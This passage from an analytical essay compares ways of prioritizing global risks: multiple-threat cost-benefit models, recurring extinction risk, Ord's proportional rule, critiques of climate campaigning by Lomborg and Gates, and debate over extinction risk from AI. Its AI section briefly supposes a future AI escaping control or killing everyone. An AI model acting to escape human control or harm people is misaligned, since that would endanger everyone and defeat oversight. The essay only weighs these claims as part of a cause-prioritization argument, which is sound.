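| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.344 | 1.37 |

If people could avert only one threat, they should choose the first, but the best set of threats to avert excludes it. Averting the second and third together costs 36 percent of consumption, slightly more than averting the first, and brings a larger benefit. Once those two are averted, averting the first is no longer worth a third of the remaining consumption. People who start with the best single choice and keep adding threats as long as the value rises will stop at a value of 1.39 and miss the best set.

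Ranking threats by benefit-cost ratio doesn't always give the best policy. It would have worked for these threats, because the second and third have higher ratios than the first. But in another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, B is 8 and K is 0.4 for one threat, and B is 36 and K is 4 for the other. Although the first has a ratio of 20 and the second a ratio of 9, the best policy is to avert only the second. In general, an analyst has to compare every possible set of threats to avert, and seven threats give 128 sets.

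### Seven threats, with rough numbers

Martin and Pindyck illustrate the rule with seven threats. The last two columns show the largest share of consumption people would pay to remove each threat, and whether the best set includes it.

| Threat | Expected number per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Worth when η is 2 | Worth when η is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
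| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, accept | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, accept |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, accept |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, accept | 2.0%, accept |

Averting any one of the seven threats is worth more than it costs, so an analyst who considered them one at a time would recommend averting them all. The rule selects only five when η is 2 and four when η is 4. Averting climate catastrophe is worth almost the same as averting bioterrorism when η is 2, but more than twice as much when η is 4. This is because climate catastrophe is rarer but more damaging, and a high η gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

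The published figures imply that using the simpler method, and so averting all seven threats instead of the best set, is as bad as losing about 1 percent of consumption when η is 2, and about 2 percent when it is 4. That is a lot of money, but the uncertainty in the inputs could easily matter more. For nuclear terrorism, one expert put the chance of an attack on the United States at about 50 percent in ten years, while others said 5 percent, and Martin and Pindyck took roughly the average. They found no estimate of the cost of preventing a pandemic, so they guessed. They also left out nuclear war and asteroids. They call the numbers "speculative and largely illustrative".

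The effect also depends on η being above 1. Background risk can leave people poorer, so averting a catastrophe saves them fewer dollars, but each dollar matters more to them. When wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, η is 1 and these two changes cancel, so an analyst can judge each threat on its own. Open Philanthropy's scale is based on that assumption, so a funder that uses it has no reason to adopt Martin and Pindyck's rule.

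The other condition is that the projects are large compared with the economy, or that there are many of them. If society faces many small threats, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption but costs 1.5 percent, it should avert only 17 when η is 2 and only six when η is 4. Actual proposals are much smaller. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cost the United States about 0.14 percent of its output over ten years and remove about a twentieth of the risk they estimate. Spending on that scale hardly changes how rich people are, so it has little effect on the case for averting other threats.

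### When the catastrophe is extinction

People can lose half their income in one catastrophe and suffer another later, but extinction can happen only once, so humanity has to survive every threat. If the threats are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each.

| Risks removed | Survival with two risks of 90 percent | Survival with risks of 10 and 20 percent |
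|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 72% |
| One | 10% | 80% or 90% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

With two risks of 90 percent, removing either one alone adds 9 percentage points to the chance of survival. Removing both adds 99, more than five times the sum of the separate gains. Removing one does little good if the other will probably kill everyone anyway, so removing either makes it more valuable to remove the other. With risks of 10 and 20 percent, the separate gains are 8 and 18 points and the joint gain is 28, so treating the risks separately gives nearly the right answer. In Martin and Pindyck's case, removing one threat made it less valuable to remove the other, because people who have avoided one loss can bear the next more easily.

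In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed budget among risks to maximize the chance of surviving them all, assuming that each extra dollar spent on a risk adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio, which is the current chance of surviving that risk divided by how much the whole budget would raise that chance. Suppose humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving one threat and a 70 percent chance of surviving another, and the budget could raise either chance by 25 points. Spending everything on the first threat gives an overall chance of 38.5 percent, compared with 35 percent for an even split and 28.5 percent for spending everything on the second. When the ratios are closer together, the best plan is to spend on the risk with the lowest ratio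 until its ratio matches the next lowest, then divide the rest.

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people see this by asking 2,072 Americans, across three versions of an experiment, to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Participants spread the money too evenly. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Telling them the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the chance of surviving each risk didn't improve their choices. Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers show decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in the total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one.

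However, the imaginary risks in the experiment were often far higher than most estimates of real ones. In an online discussion of the study, a commenter pointed out that when every risk is at most 10 percent, the gains from reducing each one can nearly be added together. Elga agreed and calculated that if the chances of surviving two threats are 90 and 99 percent, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10 percent more than the same improvement in the second. On Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics, the difference is about 7 percent. Uncertainty about what the money would achieve is much larger than that, so a funder looking only at this century can assess these risks separately.

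### Risk that returns every century

The picture changes over many centuries, because even a modest risk becomes a large one if it keeps returning. Suppose that humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century, and that every century it survives is worth the same amount, v. Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same future again, so

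W = (1 − r) × (v + W)

If somebody removes this century's risk and leaves all later risks as they are, humanity is certain to gain v and then face that future. The value becomes v + W, so the gain is

(v + W) − W = v

Removing all of this century's risk therefore adds exactly one century of expected value, however high the risk was, because the first equation implies that v + W equals v ÷ r. At a risk of 20 percent, surviving this century is worth five centuries, and removing the risk raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. At 2 percent, surviving is worth fifty centuries, but removing the risk raises the chance by only 2 points. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 percent and half a century when it is 2 percent.

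*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, uses this model, which comes from Ord. Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, because a species in constant danger doesn't have a long future to protect.

The conclusion holds under several changes to the model. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is worth half of the present century instead of a tenth. If all centuries are equally valuable, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century at once would be worth only five-ninths of a century. Faster growth in value can make the benefit much larger, but mostly when the risk is low.

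Even one century of human life is worth a lot. Eight billion people living for a century is 800 billion years of life, so removing a hundredth of this century's risk would be worth 8 billion years. At Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per healthy year, that reduction would justify spending up to $800 billion.

But the effect on a particular programme can be severe. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculated Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for a $250 billion programme that removes 1 percent of the extinction risk from engineered disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had counted a million years of future people without allowing for any other threat. The table shows the cost per year of life if the biological risk is 0.014 percent a century, the highest of their figures based on past attacks and wars.

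| Total extinction risk per century | Programme lowers biological risk in every century | Programme lowers it in this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $18 | $1,800 |
| 20 percent | $7,100 | $35,000 |

When the benefit lasts forever, a total risk 20 times as high makes each year of life about 400 times as expensive, because the future is shorter on average and the programme has fewer centuries in which to work. The last column is fairer for a programme that runs for a century. If the biological risk is 2 percent, the survey's highest estimate, and the total risk is 20 percent, each year of life would cost about $250.

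Thorstad's argument is much weaker when we count only the benefits to people alive today. If they would live another 32.5 years on average, background risk of 20 percent a century reduces the years of life saved by less than 4 percent. A government that uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore largely ignore background risk.

### If the risk later falls

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay high. Ord and others think humanity is passing through a dangerous period, often called the time of perils, and will be much safer if it gets through. If they are right, preventing extinction now would protect a very long future. Thorstad accepts that this could make reducing the risk astronomically valuable again, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. The next table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, in multiples of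 the present century's value, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, and protecting this century makes little difference to that.

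Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall soon. One is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but every country would prefer to leave that expense to others. Another is that settlements on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. They would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other threats.

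*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never become very low. The table supports this. Someone who gives only a 1 percent chance to the most favourable case, worth 160 centuries, should add 1.6 centuries to the value of the action, which is sixteen times its value if the risk stays at 20 percent forever. One percent isn't a vanishingly small probability, and nobody has enough evidence to rule out such a future. But the 1 percent is a guess, and almost all of the action's estimated value then depends on it.

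The risk also has to fall for every serious threat, not just one, as Rendall (2024) points out in summarising the problem in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. Ord's estimates cover only the next hundred years, but suppose for illustration that his figures for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change applied to every century.

| Permanently removed | Remaining risk per century | Expected value of the future, in centuries |
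|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2% | 7 |
| Pandemics | 10.2% | 9 |
| AI | 3.5% | 27 |
| AI and pandemics | 0.2% | 499 |

Removing the risk from AI alone adds about 21 centuries, and removing the risk from pandemics alone adds about two. Removing both adds more than 490. The two risks were small enough to consider separately over a single century, but over a long future, most of the benefit of ending one depends on somebody also ending the other.

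### Ord's proportional rule

Ord proposes that if all existential risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which are more tractable, the world should divide its spending among them in proportion to each one's share of the total risk. On his figures for the same four threats, AI would get about 74 percent of the money, pandemics 25 percent, and nuclear war and climate change less than 1 percent each.

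Ord credits the rule to Cotton-Barratt, who had stated it as a conjecture, and does not prove it. The rule follows if returns are logarithmic and each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of any risk, because marginal returns are then equal when spending is proportional to risk. Other equally simple assumptions give different answers. For example, doubling the spending on a threat might always halve the remaining risk. If so, and if the four estimates describe the risks at equal spending, the marginal return on spending x against a risk of size R is proportional to R ÷ x², so spending should be proportional to the square root of the risk.

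| Assumption about returns | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling removes the same fraction of the original risk | 74% | 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Each doubling halves the remaining risk | 56% | 32% | 6% | 6% |
| Each dollar removes the same fraction of the original risk | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nuclear war gets about eight times as much funding under the second assumption as under Ord's rule. The rule therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish, as well as on whether the threats are equally tractable, and nobody has measured either. Scientists understand how diseases spread much better than how a future AI system might escape control, which is a reason to doubt that money would work equally well against both.

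The division also depends on how accurate the risk estimates are. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that when an estimate is already high, the true risk can't be a hundred times higher but could still be orders of magnitude lower. If the risk from AI were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, its share under Ord's rule would fall from 74 percent to 3 percent, and the share for pandemics would rise to 92 percent. Even so, the rule is a reasonable starting point for a funder who knows nothing about tractability, because it keeps a small risk from getting most of the money without a specific reason.

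### Measures against several threats

Some measures work against several threats, although dividing money between threats assumes that each measure works against only one. More thorough surveillance, for example, might stop both nuclear and biological terrorism. Martin and Pindyck's model treats two threats that share a remedy as a single threat. In their three-threat example, if one measure costing 20 percent of consumption averted both the second and third threats, its value would be 2.2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.76, compared with 1.41 when people have to pay for each separately. An analyst who counted only one of the two benefits would value the measure at 1.28.

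Broad measures, which reduce several risks at once, are particularly valuable when several risks of extinction are high. If two risks are each 90 percent, halving both raises the chance of survival from 1 percent to 30 percent, while removing one raises it only to 10 percent. If the risks are 10 and 20 percent, halving both raises the chance of survival to 85.5 percent, while removing the larger one raises it to 90 percent. On Ord's figures, a measure that cut all four risks by a tenth would do as much good this century as one that cut the risk from AI by about 13 percent. A broad measure therefore has little advantage over a narrow one that works slightly better against the largest threat.

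Threats can also cause one another. The entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which might pose only a small risk of extinction by itself but could raise tensions between countries and set off a race to build AI. Preventing climate change would then also reduce the risk from AI, so an estimate of the benefit that treated the two risks as independent would be too low. Reducing one threat can also increase another. According to *High risk, low reward*, Ord opposes developing technology to deflect asteroids, because people could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth.

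To value a measure of this kind, an analyst has to estimate its effect on every threat it touches, and the estimates for its side benefits are usually weaker than those for its main purpose. Supporters of almost any project that makes governments more competent or countries friendlier could claim that it reduces every risk a little. A funder can guard against this by asking whether the measure would be worth its cost for the threat with the best evidence alone, and treating any other benefits as a bonus. Spending on health systems passes that test more easily than most measures, because it should prevent some natural pandemics regardless of its effect on engineered ones.

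## The case against campaigning for one threat

Few people who campaign about global threats compare whole sets of them, as Martin and Pindyck do. Most choose one threat and ask other people to help reduce it. The objection to such a campaign has four premises:

- The threat is real.
- Money, attention and skilled people are limited, and can move between problems.
- Some other use of them would do more good at the margin.
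- The campaign draws them away from that use.

The argument depends on all four conditions. If the threat isn't real, the campaign wastes money even if no better cause exists. If a donor has left money that the law allows only for nuclear disarmament, asking for it takes no money from malaria programmes. If no other use does more good, the campaign is sending money where it should go. If the money would otherwise have been spent on luxuries, the campaign isn't taking it from a better cause.

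Campaigners often put most of their effort into proving that the threat is real, which doesn't prove any of the other premises. Large asteroids are a real threat, for example, but searching for the last few undiscovered ones would save very few lives per dollar.

Even when all four premises are true, the campaign may do more good than harm. Suppose it raises $10 million for a threat where each dollar does 4 units of good, while a dollar for malaria does 10. If $3 million of the money comes from malaria programmes and the rest from spending that did no good, the campaign gains 40 million units and loses 30 million. If $5 million comes from malaria programmes, the loss rises to 50 million. The campaign breaks even when 40 percent of its money comes from malaria programmes, so a critic needs to know roughly how much the better cause lost, not just that it lost something.

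A milder criticism applies wherever the money came from. Campaigners' time is limited too, and someone who can raise $10 million for this threat might have raised the same sum for malaria and done two and a half times as much good. That makes the campaign a missed opportunity, which is different from making the world worse, though people on both sides of these arguments often confuse the two.

### Lomborg and Gates on climate priorities

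Lomborg has been making this objection to climate campaigns for twenty-five years. He first made it against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that committed rich countries to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. According to *The naive optimist*, an early review of his work in Times Higher Education, he argued that the treaty would cost industrialised countries 2 percent of their national product and delay warming by only five or six years, and that the same money could give everyone in the world clean drinking water. The reviewer called this comparison "facile".

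Lomborg repeated the argument in a medical journal, writing that the yearly cost of Kyoto to the European Union would pay for basic health care, education, family planning, water and sanitation for everybody who lacked them. edie's *Kyoto will only postpone global warming* reports that Anthony McMichael, of the Australian National University, replied that this ignored the wider ecological and social effects of environmental change. Others disputed Lomborg's science. Rennie (2001), in *Misleading Math about the Earth*, introduced critiques by four specialists and called Lomborg's book a failure as a description of the state of the world. These disputes were mostly about how much good each option would do, and they did not settle whether a government that dropped Kyoto would spend the savings on water. The United States never ratified the treaty and did not fund water for everybody who lacked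 it.

Lomborg (2020), in *Climate change is important—but it shouldn’t distract us from other crucial problems*, wrote that spending about $6 billion a year on tuberculosis would save nearly 1.6 million lives annually, at $3,750 each. He estimated that a quarter of foreign aid went to climate projects. The article came from a book, and Bob Ward (2020), in *A closer examination of the fantastical numbers in Bjorn Lomborg’s new book*, described the book's figures as outdated, misinterpreted or invented. Ward mainly objected to the claim that 3.75°C of warming by 2100 would be optimal. If Ward is right, the world should cut emissions by more than Lomborg thinks, but the tuberculosis programme would still cost $3,750 per life.

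Climate campaigners usually answer that the world should address both climate change and the needs of poor people. "But we actually don't," Lomborg wrote in a column in The Namibian, after the World Bank had said it would put 45 percent of its funding, or about $40 billion a year, towards climate change. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks "both" settles how to divide a fixed sum. However, it shows only that poor people's needs are unmet, which might have nothing to do with climate spending.

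He also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that incomes would be 3.34 times today's level by 2100 if governments did little about warming, compared with 3.5 times without climate change, a loss of less than 5 percent. Because this figure is based on average income, it barely reflects the losses of people who earn very little.

Gill and Lomborg (2026), in *The Rich World's Climate Distraction*, applied the same argument to development banks in general. Indermit Gill is a former chief economist of the World Bank. A French summary of their article, Messéant (2026), in *Climat et développement*, gives the main figures. The number of poor people stopped falling after 2016, when new United Nations goals put more emphasis on climate change. In 2025 development banks put more than $103 billion into climate projects, nearly half of their financing, and the World Bank's share was 48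 percent. Gill and Lomborg argue that a dollar spent on solar panels can't pay for a school, and that nutrition, health and education return $40 to $110 per dollar. They add that raising incomes by 10 percent could free nearly 100 million people from high exposure to climate risks.

The timing is weak evidence, because the years after 2016 also included a pandemic and several wars. Development also hasn't lost the whole $103 billion, since a solar plant can give a clinic its first reliable electricity. Robinson (2026) argues in *What Kind of World Bank Do We Need?* that the debate misses the point because countries want growth that is clean and resilient as well as fast. This argument holds for projects that serve both aims, but a bank with money for only one project still has to choose between the solar plant and a nutrition programme.

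The objection also weakens as the campaign loses influence. Lomborg (2026) wrote in February that the push to reshape society for the climate had collapsed, and noted that the president of the European Commission had not mentioned the climate transition in her speech at Davos. Bank lending changes more slowly than speeches, so he could be right both that the campaign has collapsed and that it still affects lending. But a campaign in retreat is less likely to explain what poor countries will lack in future.

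Bill Gates's version of the argument was harder to dismiss because he has funded work on both climate change and global health. In *Three tough truths about climate* (2025), a memo to delegates at that year's UN climate summit, he said that climate change was serious but would not end civilisation, and that poverty and disease were bigger problems for most poor people. Rich countries were cutting aid, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, would have 25 percent less money over the next five years than over the previous five. Since 2000 it had spent $22 billion and prevented 19 million deaths, at a little over $1,000 each. Gates complained that weak climate projects were taking money and attention from better ones, such as research to make clean energy cheap.

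The memo contains two different rules for dividing money. Gates writes that the world should deal with climate change, disease and poverty in proportion to the suffering they cause, and later that it should rank every effort by how cheaply it saves and improves lives. The two rules agree only under special assumptions, such as logarithmic returns and equal tractability, and the second is the better guide when they conflict.

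### What climate scientists and economists reply

McDermott (2025) reports in *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus* that Gates told reporters he would let the temperature rise by another 0.1°C to get rid of malaria. He seems to have thought this an easy choice, but by one economist's figures, the two harms are about the same size. Wagner (2025), in *How to Measure Climate Progress*, puts the toll at about 0.0002 deaths for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted today. The UN's climate panel estimates that a trillion tons warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so 0.1°C corresponds to about 220 billion tons, or 44 million deaths by the end of the century. Malaria, at 600,000 deaths a year, would kill 45 million people over 75 years.

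Malaria mostly kills young children, so it takes more years of life. Both totals could also turn out much lower. Gates cites a finding by the Climate Impact Lab, which studies the costs of warming, that economic growth in poor countries would cut projected climate deaths by more than half. Warming also does harm that a count of deaths leaves out. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, told McDermott that he accepted human wellbeing as the main aim but asked what would happen to the natural world. Anyone who values nature for its own sake has to count the damage to it as part of the harm from climate change.

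But the costs are far from equal. At an assumed $50 per ton, avoiding 220 billion tons would cost $11 trillion. Gates gave the reporters a smaller example, a project that costs several million dollars and avoids 10,000 tons, and said it "just doesn't make the cut". By Wagner's figure, 10,000 tons cause two deaths. If the project costs $3 million, that is $1.5 million per life saved, several hundred times what GiveWell's top charities usually need to save a life.

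To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, a climate project would have to avoid a ton of emissions for $1. Research might do that, though buying solar panels for a village won't. Gates reports that forecasts of the world's emissions in 2040 have fallen by 20 billion tons a year over the past decade, largely because clean energy became cheap. A $100 million research programme would have to avoid 100 million tons, which it could do by bringing a reduction of 20 billion tons a year forward by two days. Nobody can be sure which research will do this, but the target isn't absurd, and it explains why Gates and Lomborg both want more energy research while opposing much other climate spending.

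The most damaging reply to Gates is that money saved on clean energy would probably not go to charity. In The Climate Brink's *On the Gates climate memo*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather points out that the world spent more than $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, and that middle-income and rich countries spent nearly all of it on their own power stations, cables and cars. If the United States cut its green energy subsidies, it would probably spend the savings on something else at home. Wagner adds that solar power now grows because it is profitable, so most of the money behind it was never available to charity.

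This reply defeats the objection for most of the world's climate spending, but Hausfather accepts that it doesn't work for aid. He thinks emission cuts should have a lower priority in the poorest countries, that money already going there should do the most good for the people there, and that lenders should reconsider their limits on financing natural gas in Africa. Gill and Lomborg's complaint is mainly about aid. The two sides disagree less about what to fund in Malawi than about whether to describe climate action and development as competing goals.

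Jeffrey Sachs told McDermott that there was no reason to set them against each other, because both were "utterly feasible". The rich world could certainly afford both. But in *Beyond the Trillions*, Charley Ward (2026) estimates that meeting the UN's development goals and the world's climate commitments would take about $500 billion a year in additional official finance, and calls transfers on that scale unrealistic. Aid budgets fell sharply in 2025. Whoever divides this year's aid has to work with the existing budget, even if a better government would have made it larger. Ward also lists measures that need little money, such as making it harder to hide wealth abroad. Campaigns for these compete with other causes mainly for attention.

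Another reply is that climate change isn't a separate problem. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told Axios that most of Bill Gates's memo was "really great" but that she would have framed it very differently (*How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate*, 2025). People see climate change as the last in a row of buckets, each holding one of the world's problems, she said, but it is a hole in all the others because it worsens hunger, disease and poverty (Covering Climate Now, *The Bill Gates Memo*, 2025). Recent estimates support her view that it hurts poor people in particular. A 2026 Climate Impact Lab report projects 430,000 extra deaths a year from changing temperatures by 2050, mostly in places with little electricity or cooling (Banerji, *Climate change could bring more air conditioning for the rich*).

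An analyst should include all of that harm when estimating the damage from emissions, but this doesn't show that the next dollar should go towards limiting warming. Suppose $100 million of health spending would save 20,000 lives and warming would undo 5 percent of the gain. Preventing that loss would save 1,000 lives, so at $5,000 per life it is worth $5 million to this programme. Warming affects thousands of other programmes too, and the total loss may be enormous, but a donor has to compare it with the cost of preventing it. Spending on development also reduces some of the harm from warming, because richer and healthier people survive heat and floods better.

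Hausfather also thinks that Gates is too relaxed about the risk of more warming than expected. Present policies point to about 2.7°C by 2100, but the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect, and the same emissions could produce 3.7°C or even more than 4°C. Damage probably rises faster than temperature, so this uncertainty strengthens the case for cutting emissions. How much it does so depends on how steeply damage rises. If 1.7°C and 3.7°C are equally likely, the expected damage is 14 percent higher than at a certain 2.7°C when damage grows with the square of warming, and 41 percent higher when it grows with the cube. Corrections of that size matter for a country's energy policy, but they are too small to change the ranking when a good health charity does several hundred times as much good per dollar as a poor climate project. A small chance of something far worse might change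 it, but the case would then depend on the argument about tiny chances of vast harm.

He also worries that near-term benefits would come with harm that is almost impossible to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but a child's death from measles is also irreversible, so permanence alone is not a reason to favour the climate. It is more useful to compare preventing a harm now with preventing it later. A sea wall costs less than rebuilding a flooded city, as Hausfather points out, which is a good reason to pay for some adaptation early.

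Some climate researchers sided with Gates. Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, calls climate change a real but relative risk and global temperature a poor target for policy. Hausfather and Hayhoe agree that climate change won't cause human extinction, but complain that hardly any scientist said it would. This matters for a campaign that claims no problem is more important than climate change, because it has to defend that comparison. A campaign can call warming a grave problem and ask a rich country to cut its own emissions without ranking it against other problems.

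### Extinction from AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers signed it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, that making this risk a global priority would distract people from existing harms of AI, such as surveillance and biased decisions, and from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers.

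Richards and colleagues compared AI with asteroids. An impact could kill everyone, but the world rightly spends little on preventing one because it is so unlikely. The comparison works only if extinction from AI is similarly unlikely. They thought it was, because a hostile AI would need a fully automated economy or control of weapons of mass destruction, and people would have several chances to step in before then. The median estimate in the survey of AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent for extinction or similar loss of control. Five percent is 6,000 times the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth this century. The survey may be badly wrong, but their argument requires it to be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Their evidence for an error that large was a set of obstacles that looked further from being overcome in 2023 than they do now.

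Richards and colleagues also claimed that work on extinction gets in the way of work on present harms, but not the reverse. If attention is finite, however, a regulator who spends a year on biased hiring software has a year less for everything else, including extinction. The claim could still hold if work on present harms also made extinction less likely while work on extinction did nothing for the present. But they accepted that some research on existential risk, such as how to detect manipulation by AI systems, would help straight away. Their better evidence is a conflict between particular rules, which is a reason to object to a specific rule. For example, limits on publishing AI models might keep dangerous systems out of the wrong hands, but they could also make companies less open and protect monopolies.

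Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued more carefully that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that most people who signed the statement seemed to think runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, and that people misusing AI would do serious damage long before any AI acted alone. They also argued that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. This argument depends on runaway AI being some way off, which is much harder to assume now because AI has advanced so quickly since 2023.

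Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They accept the conclusion that Lazar and colleagues meant as a challenge, and want governments to stop companies from building such AI. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they answer that the world is "big enough for multiple issues". On its own, this amounts to "we should do both" and has the same weakness. Nuclear war and engineered disease may both be real threats, but a legislator with one free afternoon can spend it on only one of them.

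The rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is stronger because it compares AI with other threats. They point out that companies spend a significant part of the world's economy on making AI more capable, while nobody invests tens of billions of dollars in making viruses deadlier. They add that AI makes its owners richer until it crosses some unknown threshold and kills everyone, so each company has a reason to continue. They think a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Anyone who believes that has good reason to rank AI first, if campaigning can change the outcome. But most researchers put the risk far lower, and the comparison with viruses shows that the danger is growing, not how large it is.

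80,000 Hours moved in the same direction in 2025. It announced that its new work would focus on helping people work toward a safe transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It thought companies might build such systems by 2030, that the risks were serious and that few people were working to reduce them. It kept its older articles on other problems online. Some readers objected that newcomers would lose a well-known place to compare causes, and that people better suited to global health or animal welfare would get less help.

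80,000 Hours spent more than a decade comparing problems before it chose one, so its focus on AI safety isn't single-cause advocacy in the strict sense. Critics worry that as more people work on AI safety, each new one will probably add less, and that an adviser that puts little new work into other problems may be slow to notice when one of them has become the better choice.

### Defences of campaigning for one cause

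Campaigners who admit they haven't compared their threat with others can still justify their work, for example as part of a division of labour. A defence lawyer isn't expected to argue the prosecution's case, because a judge hears both sides. Similarly, a campaigner for nuclear disarmament can leave governments and funders to weigh nuclear war against malaria. This argument works if someone actually makes the comparison and each problem has a competent advocate. Neither condition holds very well at present. Few researchers compare projects across causes, and people poisoned by lead have had far fewer advocates than people with cancer. Campaigners who rely on this argument should be able to name the people who make the comparison and show that those people seldom hear the case for acting on their threat.

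Expertise justifies a specialist's choice of career better than it justifies her appeal for money. Suppose a specialist in nuclear arms control gets twenty times as much done in that field as she would in public health. She should stay unless health work is more than twenty times as valuable per unit of effort, and it may not be. Her training doesn't give donors the same reason to favour arms control, because they can give to malaria programmes just as easily. Her knowledge helps her judge which treaty would reduce the risk most, but it gives her no special authority to tell donors that a treaty is worth more than bed nets. She would need evidence on both to make that claim.

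Many campaigners say that the public can take in only one message at a time, and they may well be right. A charity that asks for money to fight one disease probably raises more than one that presents a table of eleven. But suppose that a simple appeal raises $10 million, while a more careful one raises $6 million for programmes that do twice as much good per dollar. The careful appeal then does 20 percent more good. To justify the simple appeal, a campaigner would have to show that it raises enough extra money to make up for funding less effective programmes, and that this money isn't diverted from better causes. Campaigners can also keep a message short without making the exaggerated claim that nothing else matters.

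Some goals need concentrated effort because money below a threshold achieves little. Suppose a law is worth 100,000 years of healthy life, and campaigners need $20 million for an even chance of passing it and have no chance with less. At the start, the expected gain is 50,000 healthy years at $400 each, which is too expensive to meet Coefficient Giving's bar of $100. Once they have spent $15 million, the remaining $5 million buys the same expected gain at $100 per year. A donor could therefore be right to refuse the first request and accept the last. The campaigner has to show where the threshold is and why the money in hand will reach it, and one who has claimed to be close for ten years probably doesn't know where it is.

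The most ambitious defence is that the threat is so likely and so near that it outranks everything else. Even Lomborg accepts this in principle, saying in GZERO World's *Challenging the climate change narrative with Bjorn Lomborg* that if global warming were like a meteor about to extinguish all life, people should think about nothing else. He concedes slightly too much, because spending on a certain catastrophe is pointless if the money can't prevent it. The table shows the most a donor should pay to remove a thousandth of the risk from a threat that would kill 8 billion people, when the alternative is a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

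| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Most a donor should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 million | $20 billion |
| 10 percent | 800,000 | $4 billion |
| 1 percent | 80,000 | $400 million |
| 0.01 percent | 800 | $4 million |

If the threat from AI is as probable as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a programme that removed only a thousandth of the risk could cost $20 billion and still do more good per dollar than the best health charities. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the same programme would beat those charities only if it cost less than $4 million. A campaigner therefore has to defend both the probability and the claim that the programme would remove a thousandth of the risk rather than a millionth. People arguing about AI usually concentrate on the probability. The date also matters, because people may find cheaper ways to reduce a threat that is fifty years away,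 but there is no time to wait for better evidence about one that could arrive within five years.

### A checklist, applied to one campaign

Anyone deciding whether to support a campaign can ask five questions.

1. What would the next dollar, law or recruit achieve?
2. Where would those resources have gone otherwise?
3. How much good would they have done there, by the same measure?
4. Does the answer survive a tenfold error in the weakest number?
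5. What evidence would make the campaigners change their request?

Suppose a campaign asked the World Bank to move $100 million from nutrition and health programmes in very poor countries to solar farms in the same countries. If the farms avoid emissions at $50 per ton, the money would avoid 2 million tons, which on Wagner's figure would prevent 400 deaths by the end of the century. Because the campaign specifies where the money comes from, we know what it displaces. At $5,000 per life, the nutrition and health programmes would have saved 20,000 people, fifty times as many.

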